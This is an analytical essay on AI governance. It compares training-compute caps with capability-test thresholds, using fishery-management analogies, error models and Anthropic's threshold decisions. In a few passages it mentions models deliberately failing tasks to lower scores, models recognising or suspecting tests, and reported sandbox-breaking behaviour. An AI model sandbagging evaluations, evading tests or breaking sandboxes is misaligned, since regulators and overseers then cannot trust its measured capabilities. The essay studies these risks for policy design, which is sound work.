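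Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates why with a hypothetical method that saves half the compute in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 99.9% in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers limited to small runs would see a modest improvement and might drop the idea.

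A cap could therefore slow progress by more than Barnett's count suggests, but only if it is low enough to affect experiments. A cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP per training run would affect almost none of them. Barnett concludes in the later paper that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

### How long a lead in compute lasts

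Companies with far less compute than the leaders have so far stayed only months behind. Many of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached its score on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most leading open-weight models trailed by two to six months at release.

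Epoch AI's index gives a similar result, with an average lag of four months since January 2026 and three months in an earlier comparison. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The difference in resources is much larger than these lags might suggest. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026* summarises the views of the researcher Nathan Lambert, who is surprised that the leaders' advantage in compute has not widened the gap. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores,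 so the true lag may be longer than the benchmarks indicate.

A regulator can't infer the effect of a cap directly from these lags, because the followers have had the leaders' models to study and copy. If a cap stopped everyone from training the stronger model, developers would have to find the improvements themselves, which would probably take longer than three or four months.

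## When does evaluation error favour limiting compute over limiting capability?

A compute cap fails when a model is more capable than its training compute suggested, and a capability threshold fails when a test makes a dangerous model look safe. At the same level of risk, a regulator can allow more development under whichever rule has the smaller errors. Similarly, Kompas and colleagues found that average profits were higher under whichever fishing limit relied on the more predictable quantity.

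The simple model below puts the two errors on a common scale so that they can be compared. It is only an illustration, and it combines measured numbers with assumed ones.

### One scale for both errors

Write training compute as a power of ten, so that 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 25. Then measure a model's capability by the compute that a typical developer would need today to reach it. This gives

k = c + u

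where k is the model's true capability, c is its training compute, and u is its compute efficiency relative to the typical level. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as usual, c is 25, u is 1 and k is 26. The regulator can count c but has only a rough idea of u.

A capability test, converted to the same scale, gives a reading

m = k + e

where e is the error. It is negative when the test makes a model look weaker than it is.

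*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, discusses a more detailed version of this equation, in which the score is the sum of the model's ability, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and random error. Evaluators can recover the ability only if the effects of those changes average out. If they don't, a regulator who has only the scores cannot distinguish part of the error from ability. In the simple model, e therefore has a random part and a hidden bias.

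### Margins at a 5% risk

Suppose models become dangerous at level d. If the regulator caps compute at C, a model at the cap has capability C + u, so it is dangerous when u exceeds d − C. If u follows a bell curve, the regulator can keep the chance of this to a chosen level by setting

d − C = z × (standard deviation of u)

For a 5% risk, z is 1.645. With a capability threshold T, a model exactly at the danger level passes if the test understates it by more than d − T, so the regulator needs

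d − T = z × (standard deviation of e)

The two risks differ slightly. Under the cap, 5% of models trained at the limit are dangerous, whereas under the threshold, a model at the danger level has a 5% chance of passing. A more capable model would be less likely to pass.

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency, or 1.61 powers of ten, between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same developer and period. On a bell curve those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of u is about 0.63. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives a margin of 1.03 powers of ten, or about 11-fold. If a typical developer would reach the danger level with 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap would have to be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

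Nobody has measured e on this scale, so the model uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.3, roughly the effect of chance in a 100-task test. In the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted, doubling compute (0.3 powers of ten) adds about 6 points to a score of 50% and about 5 to a score of 70%. With this assumption, the threshold needs a margin of only about 3-fold.

Now suppose the test may also have a hidden bias. The regulator does not know its direction and thinks its typical size is 0.6, or 9 to 12 points. A bias of this size is not extreme, since a model in an earlier example lost 14 points by deliberately failing one in five of the tasks it could do. The total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.67, and the margin rises to about 13-fold. The cap now allows slightly more development than the threshold.

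The table's last column converts the margins into test scores, using the same equation and assuming that models become dangerous at a score of 80%. For the cap, it shows the score of a typical model at the limit. The last row uses both measurements, as explained below.

| Rule | Standard deviation of the error | Margin for a 5% risk | Score allowed if danger begins at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 0.63 | 11-fold | 64% |
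| Capability threshold, random error only | 0.30 | 3-fold | 73% |
| Capability threshold, with possible hidden bias | 0.67 | 13-fold | 63% |
| Both measurements, independent errors | 0.46 | 6-fold | 69% |

The cap and the threshold need equal margins when the uncertainty about hidden bias is about 0.55 powers of ten, or 8 to 11 points. A regulator who is confident that the bias is smaller than this should prefer the threshold. The comparison depends on uncertainty about the bias because a regulator who knew that a test understated every model by 10 points could add 10 points to each score.

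### How firm is the ranking?

The difference between 11-fold and 13-fold is too small to rely on, and reasonable changes to the assumptions can reverse it.

The 41-fold figure compares models from the same developer, but a single cap would apply to all developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times, the lowest and highest figures for the ten major developers. The highest and lowest of ten values drawn from a bell curve are typically about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so differences between developers would add a standard deviation of roughly 0.46. The total becomes 0.78 and the cap needs a 19-fold margin, so even the test with a possible hidden bias is the better choice. That margin is probably too pessimistic, since DeepSeek's figure may be too low.

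For mathematics, the 90th percentile was 186 times the 10th, which implies a margin of about 29-fold. A regulator worried about one specialised skill therefore has more reason to test for it directly.

Other considerations favour the cap. Mertens and colleagues inferred efficiency from test scores, so some of the spread they found is test error. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.3, the true spread of u would be 0.55 and the cap's margin would fall to about 8-fold. The bell curve is also assumed for convenience. A rare breakthrough in methods could produce a model far more efficient than the curve predicts, and a model that hides most of its ability could produce an equally extreme test error.

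### Using both measurements

A regulator does not have to choose between counting compute and testing. Each gives an estimate of k, and a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either if their errors are independent. The average with the smallest error gives each estimate a weight proportional to one divided by the square of its standard deviation. With 0.63 for compute and 0.67 for the test, this gives

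estimate of k = 0.53 × c + 0.47 × m

The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 0.46, so the margin falls to about 6-fold.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with a quarter of the compute that would typically make it dangerous, and a test places the model 8.5-fold below the danger level. The model would fail both a compute cap with an 11-fold margin and a capability threshold with a 13-fold margin. But the weighted average of the two measurements is just far enough below the danger level to pass. It is unlikely that the developer's methods are much better than usual and that the test also greatly understates the model's capability.

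Combining the measurements helps less when one is much better than the other. If the test's only error is the random error of 0.3, adding the compute figure reduces the margin from 3.1-fold to 2.8-fold.

The errors may also be related. Better post-training could make a model both more efficient and better at recognising tests, in which case the compute count and the test would both make it look too weak. If the two underestimates have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together, the regulator needs a margin of about 8-fold. A regulator who wrongly assumed independence and used the 6-fold margin would face a risk of about 9% instead of 5%. At a correlation of 0.8, the required margin is about 10-fold, which is hardly better than with a cap alone.

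In *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement*, Raith similarly concludes that it is generally best to pay people both for what they do and for their results. Paying for what they do exposes them to less risk, while paying for results gives them a reason to use what they know. These reasons differ from those in the model above, which concerns only measurement error.

### How long the margin lasts

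As compute efficiency rises, a typical model at a fixed cap gets closer to the danger level. The 11-fold margin lasts about two years and two months if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and about seven months at the 60-fold rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

By then the chance that a model at the cap is dangerous is 50%, so the regulator has to act much earlier. That risk rises from 5% to 10% in less than six months at the slower rate and in about seven weeks at the faster one.

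*The Price of Progress* (2025) offers some support for the slower rate, based on the cost of running models rather than training them. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, after restricting the data to open models to limit the effect of competition on prices and adjusting for falling hardware prices. But a method that makes a model cheaper to run does not always make it cheaper to train.

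Because the rate is uncertain, a cap that has to last a year needs a far larger margin. Epoch AI judges the rate to be about 10-fold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If that range is a 90% interval, the regulator has to allow a factor of 10 for expected growth and a further factor of about 18 for uncertainty about the growth and about individual models, which makes a total margin of about 180-fold.

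A capability threshold does not need this correction, because a more efficient model also scores higher. It does need revision if the test error changes, for example if newer models recognise tests more often. The 11-fold margin is therefore a fair comparison with the threshold only if the regulator keeps its estimate of typical efficiency up to date.

### Lucky scores and efficient developers

So far, the errors have been accidents, but a developer can try to turn them to its advantage.

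If a test has only random error, a model exactly at the danger level has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer may submit the model ten times and keep the lowest score, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The regulator would have to double the margin, to about 6-fold, to bring the chance back to 5%. With the hidden bias included, ten attempts raise the chance only to about 15%, because the bias stays the same each time.

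Averaging all ten results works much better than accepting the lowest. The margin falls to about 1.4-fold with random error alone and 10-fold with the possible hidden bias. With this much testing, the threshold is again slightly better than the cap. But the regulator has to know about every attempt, because otherwise a developer could run the test privately and submit only when it expects a low score. Small changes to the model between attempts could also produce new low scores by chance.

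Under a compute cap, competition selects for high efficiency. If ten developers each train a model at the cap and their efficiencies vary independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one model is dangerous. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a margin of roughly 40-fold instead of 11-fold. A single company faces the same selection if it tries ten designs and releases the best one.

The cap also changes what developers work on. Mertens and colleagues studied a period when a company that wanted a stronger model could buy more compute. Under a binding cap, developers would get ahead mainly by improving their methods, just as Australian prawn fishers turned to longer headropes when the regulator restricted hulls and engines. Typical efficiency at the cap would therefore probably be higher than past data suggest. A capability threshold instead tempts developers to build models that do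 poorly on the test but well for customers.

### Monitoring work or results

A developer usually knows more about its own methods than the regulator does. Economists have studied similar situations, in which an employer or landowner must choose between monitoring someone's work and monitoring its results.

According to *Input Control and Common Risk* (Goodhue, 1998), *Input versus output incentive schemes* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) found that monitoring output is better than monitoring input when the workers keep the profit, because able workers then put in more effort. *Input Versus Output Monitoring* (Khalil and Lawarree, 1995) showed that the better choice depends on who is the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. For example, a landowner should monitor the harvest if a farmer pays a fixed rent and keeps the rest, but should monitor the work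 if a farmhand earns a wage and the landowner keeps the harvest.

Khalil and Lawarree's result is weak evidence for a capability threshold. An AI developer resembles the tenant because it keeps the profits, which points towards monitoring capability. But the public bears much of the harm if a model is dangerous, so the developer is not the residual claimant for the losses that concern the regulator. Khalil and Lawarree also assume, according to Goodhue's summary, that monitoring work costs the same as monitoring results.

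Research on conservation deals more directly with poor measurement. *Should we pay for ecosystem service outputs, inputs or both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) describes a 2013 study of US ranchland by Melkonyan and Taylor. In that study, paying ranchers for the ecological condition of their land was the best policy if regulators could measure that condition perfectly. If they could not, regulating the ranchers' inputs might work better. This is the same trade-off as in the model above.

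White and Hanley's own model concerns farmers who protect native vegetation by giving up land and putting in effort. The regulator does not know how productive each farmer's land is. Contracts on inputs cost the regulator less than contracts on results because they reduce what farmers can gain by exaggerating their costs. If the regulator cannot observe effort, a contract that combines an input with a result can also be cost-effective. White and Hanley suggest choosing measures that are costly to fake.

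Goodhue gives the example of chicken companies, which supply their growers with chicks and feed. If growers chose their own inputs, a skilled one could claim to be less skilled and meet an easy target cheaply. Growers gain less from doing this when the company controls the inputs. An AI regulator might similarly want to set a lower compute cap for developers with better methods, which would remove some of the variation in u. But those developers would then have a reason to hide how good their methods are.

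The choice of measure also affects where people apply their skill. *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that rewarded maternity-care providers either for inputs (following recommended practices) or for better results. Both schemes reduced severe bleeding after birth by similar amounts. Highly qualified providers did better than others and tried new strategies when rewarded for results, but did no better than others when rewarded for inputs. Likewise, a good measure of danger could lead skilled developers to make models safer in ways no regulator would have thought of, but a poor measure might lead them to use that skill to lower scores without making models safer.

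Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, show that an owner who can monitor only one of two inputs, and is uncertain enough about conditions, should monitor the cheaper one, because the manager will use the expensive one sparingly anyway. This is a possible objection to monitoring frontier compute, which is very expensive. But companies racing for the strongest model have not used compute sparingly, and the cheaper input, better methods, is hard to measure.

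Dewatripont and Maskin also find that monitoring both inputs can be worse than monitoring one. If the manager's first choice reveals private information, both sides may want to rewrite the contract before the second choice. Because they expect this, they cannot write as good a contract at the start. A regulator that combines a compute limit with a later test could have a related problem if developers expect it to relax the test once they have paid for training.

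### Where the fishery comparison fails

Some parts of the fishery problem have close counterparts in AI, but others do not.

| Fishery | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Boat-days | Training compute | Little, since officials can in principle count both |
| Catchability | Compute efficiency | Efficiency rises much faster |
| Tonnes landed | Tested capability | Inspectors can weigh fish but have to estimate capability |
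| Fish stock | No clear counterpart | Training a model does not use up other developers' capability |
| The fleet's total catch | The most capable model | One dangerous model may be enough to cause serious harm |

Catch limits in fisheries go wrong mainly because managers don't know the size of the fish stock. They know the catch itself quite accurately if crews report it honestly. In AI, the regulator is uncertain about capability, the output it is trying to limit. The rule of limiting the more predictable quantity still applies, but because there is no stock to estimate, the regulator has to compare uncertainty about how efficiently developers turn compute into capability with the error in capability tests.

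A compute cap also lacks the automatic feedback that makes effort limits attractive in fisheries, because AI has no equivalent of a fish stock. Under a fixed limit on boat-days, the catch falls when fish become scarce. A fixed compute cap instead permits stronger models as AI developers publish their discoveries, because everyone can then achieve more with each operation.

The benefit developers share may be safety from a common disaster. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model AI researchers who can follow or ignore an ethical norm that takes resources to follow. If too few follow it, everyone in the group may suffer a loss. Suppose at least three of five researchers must follow the norm to avoid this risk, each giving up 10% of their resources, and failure brings a 50% chance that everyone loses 40%. A researcher should follow the norm if exactly two others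 do, because giving up 10% is better than an expected loss of 20%, but gains by ignoring it if three others already follow it.

LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is most likely in small groups, when following the norm requires little sacrifice and people think the risk of failure is high. In their model a single violation may do no harm, but one developer of dangerous AI might cause a disaster even if all the others hold back.

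Variation between individuals also matters more in AI regulation than in fishing. A fishing manager can ignore most of the differences between skippers because they average out in the total catch. If 100 boats have catches that each vary independently by 50%, the total varies by only 5%. A regulator of AI has to worry about the most capable model, and the chance of an extreme one rises with the number of developers.

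Overfishing is often reversible, because a fleet can fish less the next year and the stock may recover if it has not collapsed. A developer can stop using a dangerous model, but that does not remove the copies. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it. Developers also save many versions during training, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that they have deleted them all. If each of 14 models has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is just over half.

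Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the spread of a new technology when some industries may be unable to give it up after a disaster. They find that adoption should be gradual, because society learns from each year without a disaster. In their equation, if a coming disaster would arrive at a rate of 20% a year, a 10% belief that one is coming would fall to about 4% after five years without one. Faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology could do more damage. Their model concerns the use of a technology, but irreversible harm is also a reason to be cautious about training it.

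A compute cap has the advantage of applying before the model exists. Developers can't test a model's full capability until they have trained it, though they can test partly trained versions. A capability threshold that blocks release may therefore take effect only after someone has had a chance to steal or misuse the model.

The benefit of testing depends on whether the regulator can reverse a bad decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies developers who expect less harm than the rest of society does. Taxes do not solve this problem in the model, because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. The best policy in the model is either to approve a system immediately or to require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw it based on the results. But the model assumes that withdrawing the system ends the harm,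 which would not be true if someone had copied it.

Nobody knows exactly where danger begins, which is a problem for both rules. Barnett warns that governments may recognise that point only after passing it. In the model, uncertainty about d adds to both errors, just as a mistaken target fishing rate affects both a TAC and a TAE. If this uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, the cap's margin rises from 11-fold to 21-fold, and the margin for a test with only random error rises from 3-fold to 9-fold. If it is a full power of ten, the margins are 88-fold and 52-fold. The test still allows more development than the cap, but its advantage shrinks from 3.5-fold when d is known exactly to 1.7-fold.

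## How much safety margin does a capability threshold need?

A regulator who keeps a capability threshold despite noisy tests has to decide how far below the danger level to set it. US fisheries managers have faced a similar decision since 2006, when Congress required annual catch limits. The guidelines that followed told managers to allow for scientific uncertainty.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off the US west coast, starts from the overfishing limit. This is the largest catch that would not count as overfishing if the stock estimate were right. The council then reduces it:

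acceptable catch = overfishing limit × e^(−z × σ)

Here σ is the typical error in the estimate, on a logarithmic scale, and z depends on the chance of overfishing that the council accepts. The value of z is 0 for a 50% chance, 0.126 for 45%, 0.253 for 40% and 1.645 for 5%. This formula is the last section's margin formula, written as a percentage cut.

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) estimated the first value of σ, 0.36, in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. They measured how much estimates for the same stock and year differed across repeated assessments of 17 stocks. If managers accept a 40% chance of overfishing, the acceptable catch is e^(−0.253 × 0.36) = 0.913 times the overfishing limit, a cut of about 9%.

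Estimates differed widely even for well-studied fish. In 15 assessments of Pacific whiting, the estimated spawning stock in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Across all 17 stocks, the variation between assessments was about 37%, twice the average error of 18% reported in the latest assessments. The error estimate from a single assessment assumes that the assessment's model is right. The standard error of an AI test has the same weakness, since it treats the tasks and setup as given. A regulator would do better to have several teams evaluate the same AI model independently and base σ on how much their results differ.

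The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommends raising σ to 0.5 for stocks with good data, 1.0 for those with moderate data and 2.0 for those with poor data. At the highest chance of overfishing the council accepts, 45%, these values put the acceptable catch 6.1%, 11.8% and 22.2% below the overfishing limit. The gap widens as an assessment ages, because its errors grow. For sablefish in 2027, the council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives an overfishing limit of 14,935 tonnes and an acceptable catch of 13,964 tonnes, which is 6.5% lower.

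These margins are small because a 45% chance is close to even odds. With a σ of 0.5, reducing the chance to 5% would cut the catch by 56%. A 6.5% margin is also small compared with the change in the sablefish estimates. The 2027 figure is 62% lower than the 2025 overfishing limit of 39,085 tonnes, although some of that drop may reflect a real decline in the stock.

Managers can accept such a high risk partly because a stock often recovers from a year of overfishing. They are more careful with marine mammals. Ralston and colleagues note that one method bases the number of deaths that triggers action on the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate. An AI regulator has reason to be even more careful, since nobody can recall every copy of a dangerous model.

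### Misses and false alarms

A regulator relying on a test can clear a dangerous model (a miss) or restrict a safe one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1 / (1 + R). A limit of 5% therefore makes sense if a miss is 19 times as bad. By the same reasoning, the Pacific council's 45% limit makes sense if a tonne of overfishing is only about 1.2 times as bad as a tonne left uncaught.

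Suppose dangerous models score 80 on average and safe ones 60, both with a standard deviation of 8 points, and one model in ten is dangerous. The table shows the best threshold for different costs and the expected results for 100 models.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Dangerous models cleared, out of 10 | Safe models restricted, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
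| 10 | 70 | 1.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 62 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.01 | 66 |

Each tenfold increase in the harm from a miss lowers the best threshold by about 7 points. If only one in a hundred models were dangerous, the best threshold would be about 8 points higher in every row.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the restriction does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that pass risky requests to an older model. Mowshowitz estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that about 5% of ordinary requests triggered the filters, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to avoid misses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

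These false alarms do fairly little harm, since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. Mowshowitz adds that without the filters, the public would have had only the weaker model. An order to stop training a safe model would do far more harm. A threshold that triggers filters can therefore be lower than one that stops training.

A developer can also keep a wide margin until its tools improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic chose this margin while it worked on reducing false alarms.

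### What testing can rule out

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may still succeed on the next one. If its chance of success is p each time, the chance that it fails n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p, about 3/n, is the value that makes this chance 5%. After 100 failures the model could still have a 3% chance of success, and after 300 failures a 1% chance. A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound to about 1.6%.

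A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success if an attacker tries 100 times. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts carry no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need to see about 5,800 attempts in a row fail.

The bound applies only to the tasks, prompts, tools and running time that the testers used, and it is invalid if the model fails on purpose.

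METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. That matches the bound, because a model that completed all 300 would have a failure rate below about 1%. METR's suite had only 228 tasks in total in early 2026. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of a mistake, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to fall short of 99% reliability. In a test for dangerous abilities, impossible tasks make a model look safer than it is, so testers should check that a person can solve every task.

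Trials with experts are much smaller. In one exercise, 16 participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's finding that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if all 16 participants had written separate reports, the chance that the next report would score higher could still be as high as 17%. The participants seem to have worked in teams, which would mean fewer reports and a higher upper bound.

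### Who bears the doubt?

A regulator can restrict a model once someone has shown that it is dangerous, or restrict it until someone has ruled that out. If the test result comes with an interval, the first rule restricts the model only when the whole interval is above the danger level, and the second restricts it unless the whole interval is below. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so for any danger level in between, the second rule would restrict the model and the first would not. If the regulator allows for the possible hidden bias described in the last section, the second rule would restrict models starting at one-thirteenth of the danger level and the first only at 13 times that level, a difference of about 160-fold.

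Who bears the burden of proof also affects who wants better tests. If the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, a noisy test protects the developer, who has little reason to pay for a more accurate one. If the developer has to rule danger out, it has a reason to pay, because a more accurate test may free its model from restrictions.

Anthropic followed the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold of substantially helping people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards it had planned for that level, including better cybersecurity. According to a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan,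 said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to make a dangerous virus with the model's help.

In 2026 Anthropic assessed its models against a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June it judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it concluded that Opus 5.5 was also below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was below it too.

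So Anthropic has judged models to be below the CB-2 threshold even when it was unsure. Opus 5.5 still has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which should reduce the harm if that judgement is wrong. But a regulator who relied on the threshold alone would want to know how much doubt the company was willing to accept, and the phrase "much less clear" does not quantify it.

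Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but asks what test result would have put it above that threshold. He also doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Each new model does a little better than the last, and someone may eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold all of them back.

Steady progress can produce a jump of this kind. Suppose a task has five steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It completes the whole task in about 3% of attempts, so a test of 20 attempts will record no successes about half the time. If a new method raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. Testers who scored each step separately would have had some warning.

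Anthropic's threshold for AI research is crossed if AI doubles the pace of the company's research and development. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz reports a central estimate of a 1.88-fold increase, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated calculations. Anthropic concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace, but Mowshowitz objects that it could not say so with confidence. Someone who accepted a 45% chance of error, as the Pacific council does, would have agreed with Anthropic, while someone who accepted only 5% would have treated the threshold as crossed.

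The day after the release, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the faster pace, and Anthropic now expected that pace from future models. Including expected progress in a threshold gives a regulator time to act, but it makes the decision depend on a forecast as well as a test.

### How often to test again

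The Pacific council's σ grows by 7.5% of its original value each year after an assessment. For a stock with good data, the cut rises from 6.1% in the first year to 10.0% in the tenth. The growth starts over after a new assessment, but not after an update that only adds recent catches to an old one. The fleet can keep fishing under an old estimate, but its allowed catch is smaller.

AI capability tests go out of date quickly. METR reports that time horizons rose about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. If a regulator sets a twofold margin in time horizon and requires a test every six months, a developer improving at that pace will use up the margin before the next test is due.

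A regulator can also set the interval between tests by compute. Under the last section's assumptions, a test with only random error needs about a 3-fold margin. If developers must test again each time training compute doubles, the model may gain a factor of two between tests, so the margin has to be about 6-fold. If they test only after every tenfold increase, it has to be about 31-fold.

A testing interval based on compute would miss gains that take little extra training compute, such as those from o1's reasoning training or from better ways of using a model after release. An interval based on time would cover these, but it may be too long during a fast training run. Requiring a test at whichever point comes first avoids both problems. Capabilities could still jump between tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they might change suddenly with scale.

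Frequent testing also causes more false alarms. In the example above, a safe model has about an 11% chance of scoring over a threshold of 70. If it is tested every month and the errors are independent, it has a 74% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A high score should therefore lead to a larger test before any lasting restriction.

The most informative tests take so much expert time that they are hard to repeat often. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* discusses how much Anthropic's decision depended on such tests. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, three months before the model's release.

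Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work than testing it in full. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes how Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be below certain thresholds because it was about as capable as Mythos 5, which had not reached them. But errors accumulate if each model is compared only with the one before. If each comparison has an independent error of 0.3 powers of ten, four in a row have a combined error of 0.6. A regulator could widen the margin with each comparison until the next full test, as the Pacific council does with updated catch figures.

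### Is the margin arbitrary?

With a 13-fold margin, many of the models a regulator restricts will be safe. The margin also depends on an assumed error and a chosen level of risk, so a critic could say the regulator can justify almost any threshold by adjusting them. Fisheries managers face the same criticism. Ralston and colleagues call their own method "somewhat ad hoc", though practical, and regard their σ as a lower bound because it leaves out several kinds of error.

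A threshold without a margin is no less arbitrary than one with a margin. Setting the limit exactly at the estimated danger level means accepting an even chance of error for a model that scores right at the limit, without having to defend that choice.

People can also dispute the two numbers on different grounds. Scientists can measure σ and revise it, as they did when they raised it from 0.36 to 0.5. Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes another study that used differences between assessments to estimate how large the margin should be. An AI regulator who bases σ on independent evaluations would still miss any bias those evaluations share, and would have to revise σ as models change. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2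 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which is a reason to use a larger σ for them.

How much risk to accept is a value judgement, but it matters less when the test is less noisy. In the example with scores of 60 and 80, a tenfold disagreement about how bad a miss would be moves the threshold by 7 points. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 8, the same disagreement would move the threshold by less than 2 points.

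Wide margins create pressure to loosen the rule. The National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025) considers raising the highest accepted chance of overfishing from 45% to 49.9%, which would shrink the 6.1% cut to about 0.1%. But since 2017, boats have caught less than a quarter of the limit for about 40% of stocks. The margin reduces the catch of those stocks little or not at all, which weakens the case for the change.

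To make that change, the council would have to amend its management plan, and its scientists, who have sole authority over the acceptable catch, would have to confirm that σ did not need to rise in response. Anthropic, by contrast, both sets its thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, objects that the company changed its description of CB-2 from giving attackers significant help to replacing scarce human experts. The new description requires a more capable model, yet the system card called the change a clarification.

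## Can compliance with each kind of limit be verified?

The margins in the last two sections assume that developers report their compute and test results honestly. A developer close to a limit has a reason to misreport either. A domestic regulator can demand records, send inspectors and impose fines. A rival state can do none of this unless a treaty allows it, and it must also consider that the other government may be helping its developers cheat.

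*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Do the resulting models comply with the rules? Did its known data centres do any other large-scale work? Does it have data centres that it hasn't declared? A developer that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice, so the whole system is about as reliable as the least reliable of the four answers.

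### Checking a company's records

A domestic regulator can start with records that companies already keep. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, log which chips each customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 methods of monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rates checking these records as ready to use. But the records do not cover chips that a developer owns, and a customer can divide its work among several providers. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

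Small errors in the count matter little, because the uncertainty about compute efficiency is much larger. In the earlier model, a compute cap needs an 11-fold margin if the count is exact, and only about a 12-fold margin if the count could be off by a factor of two.

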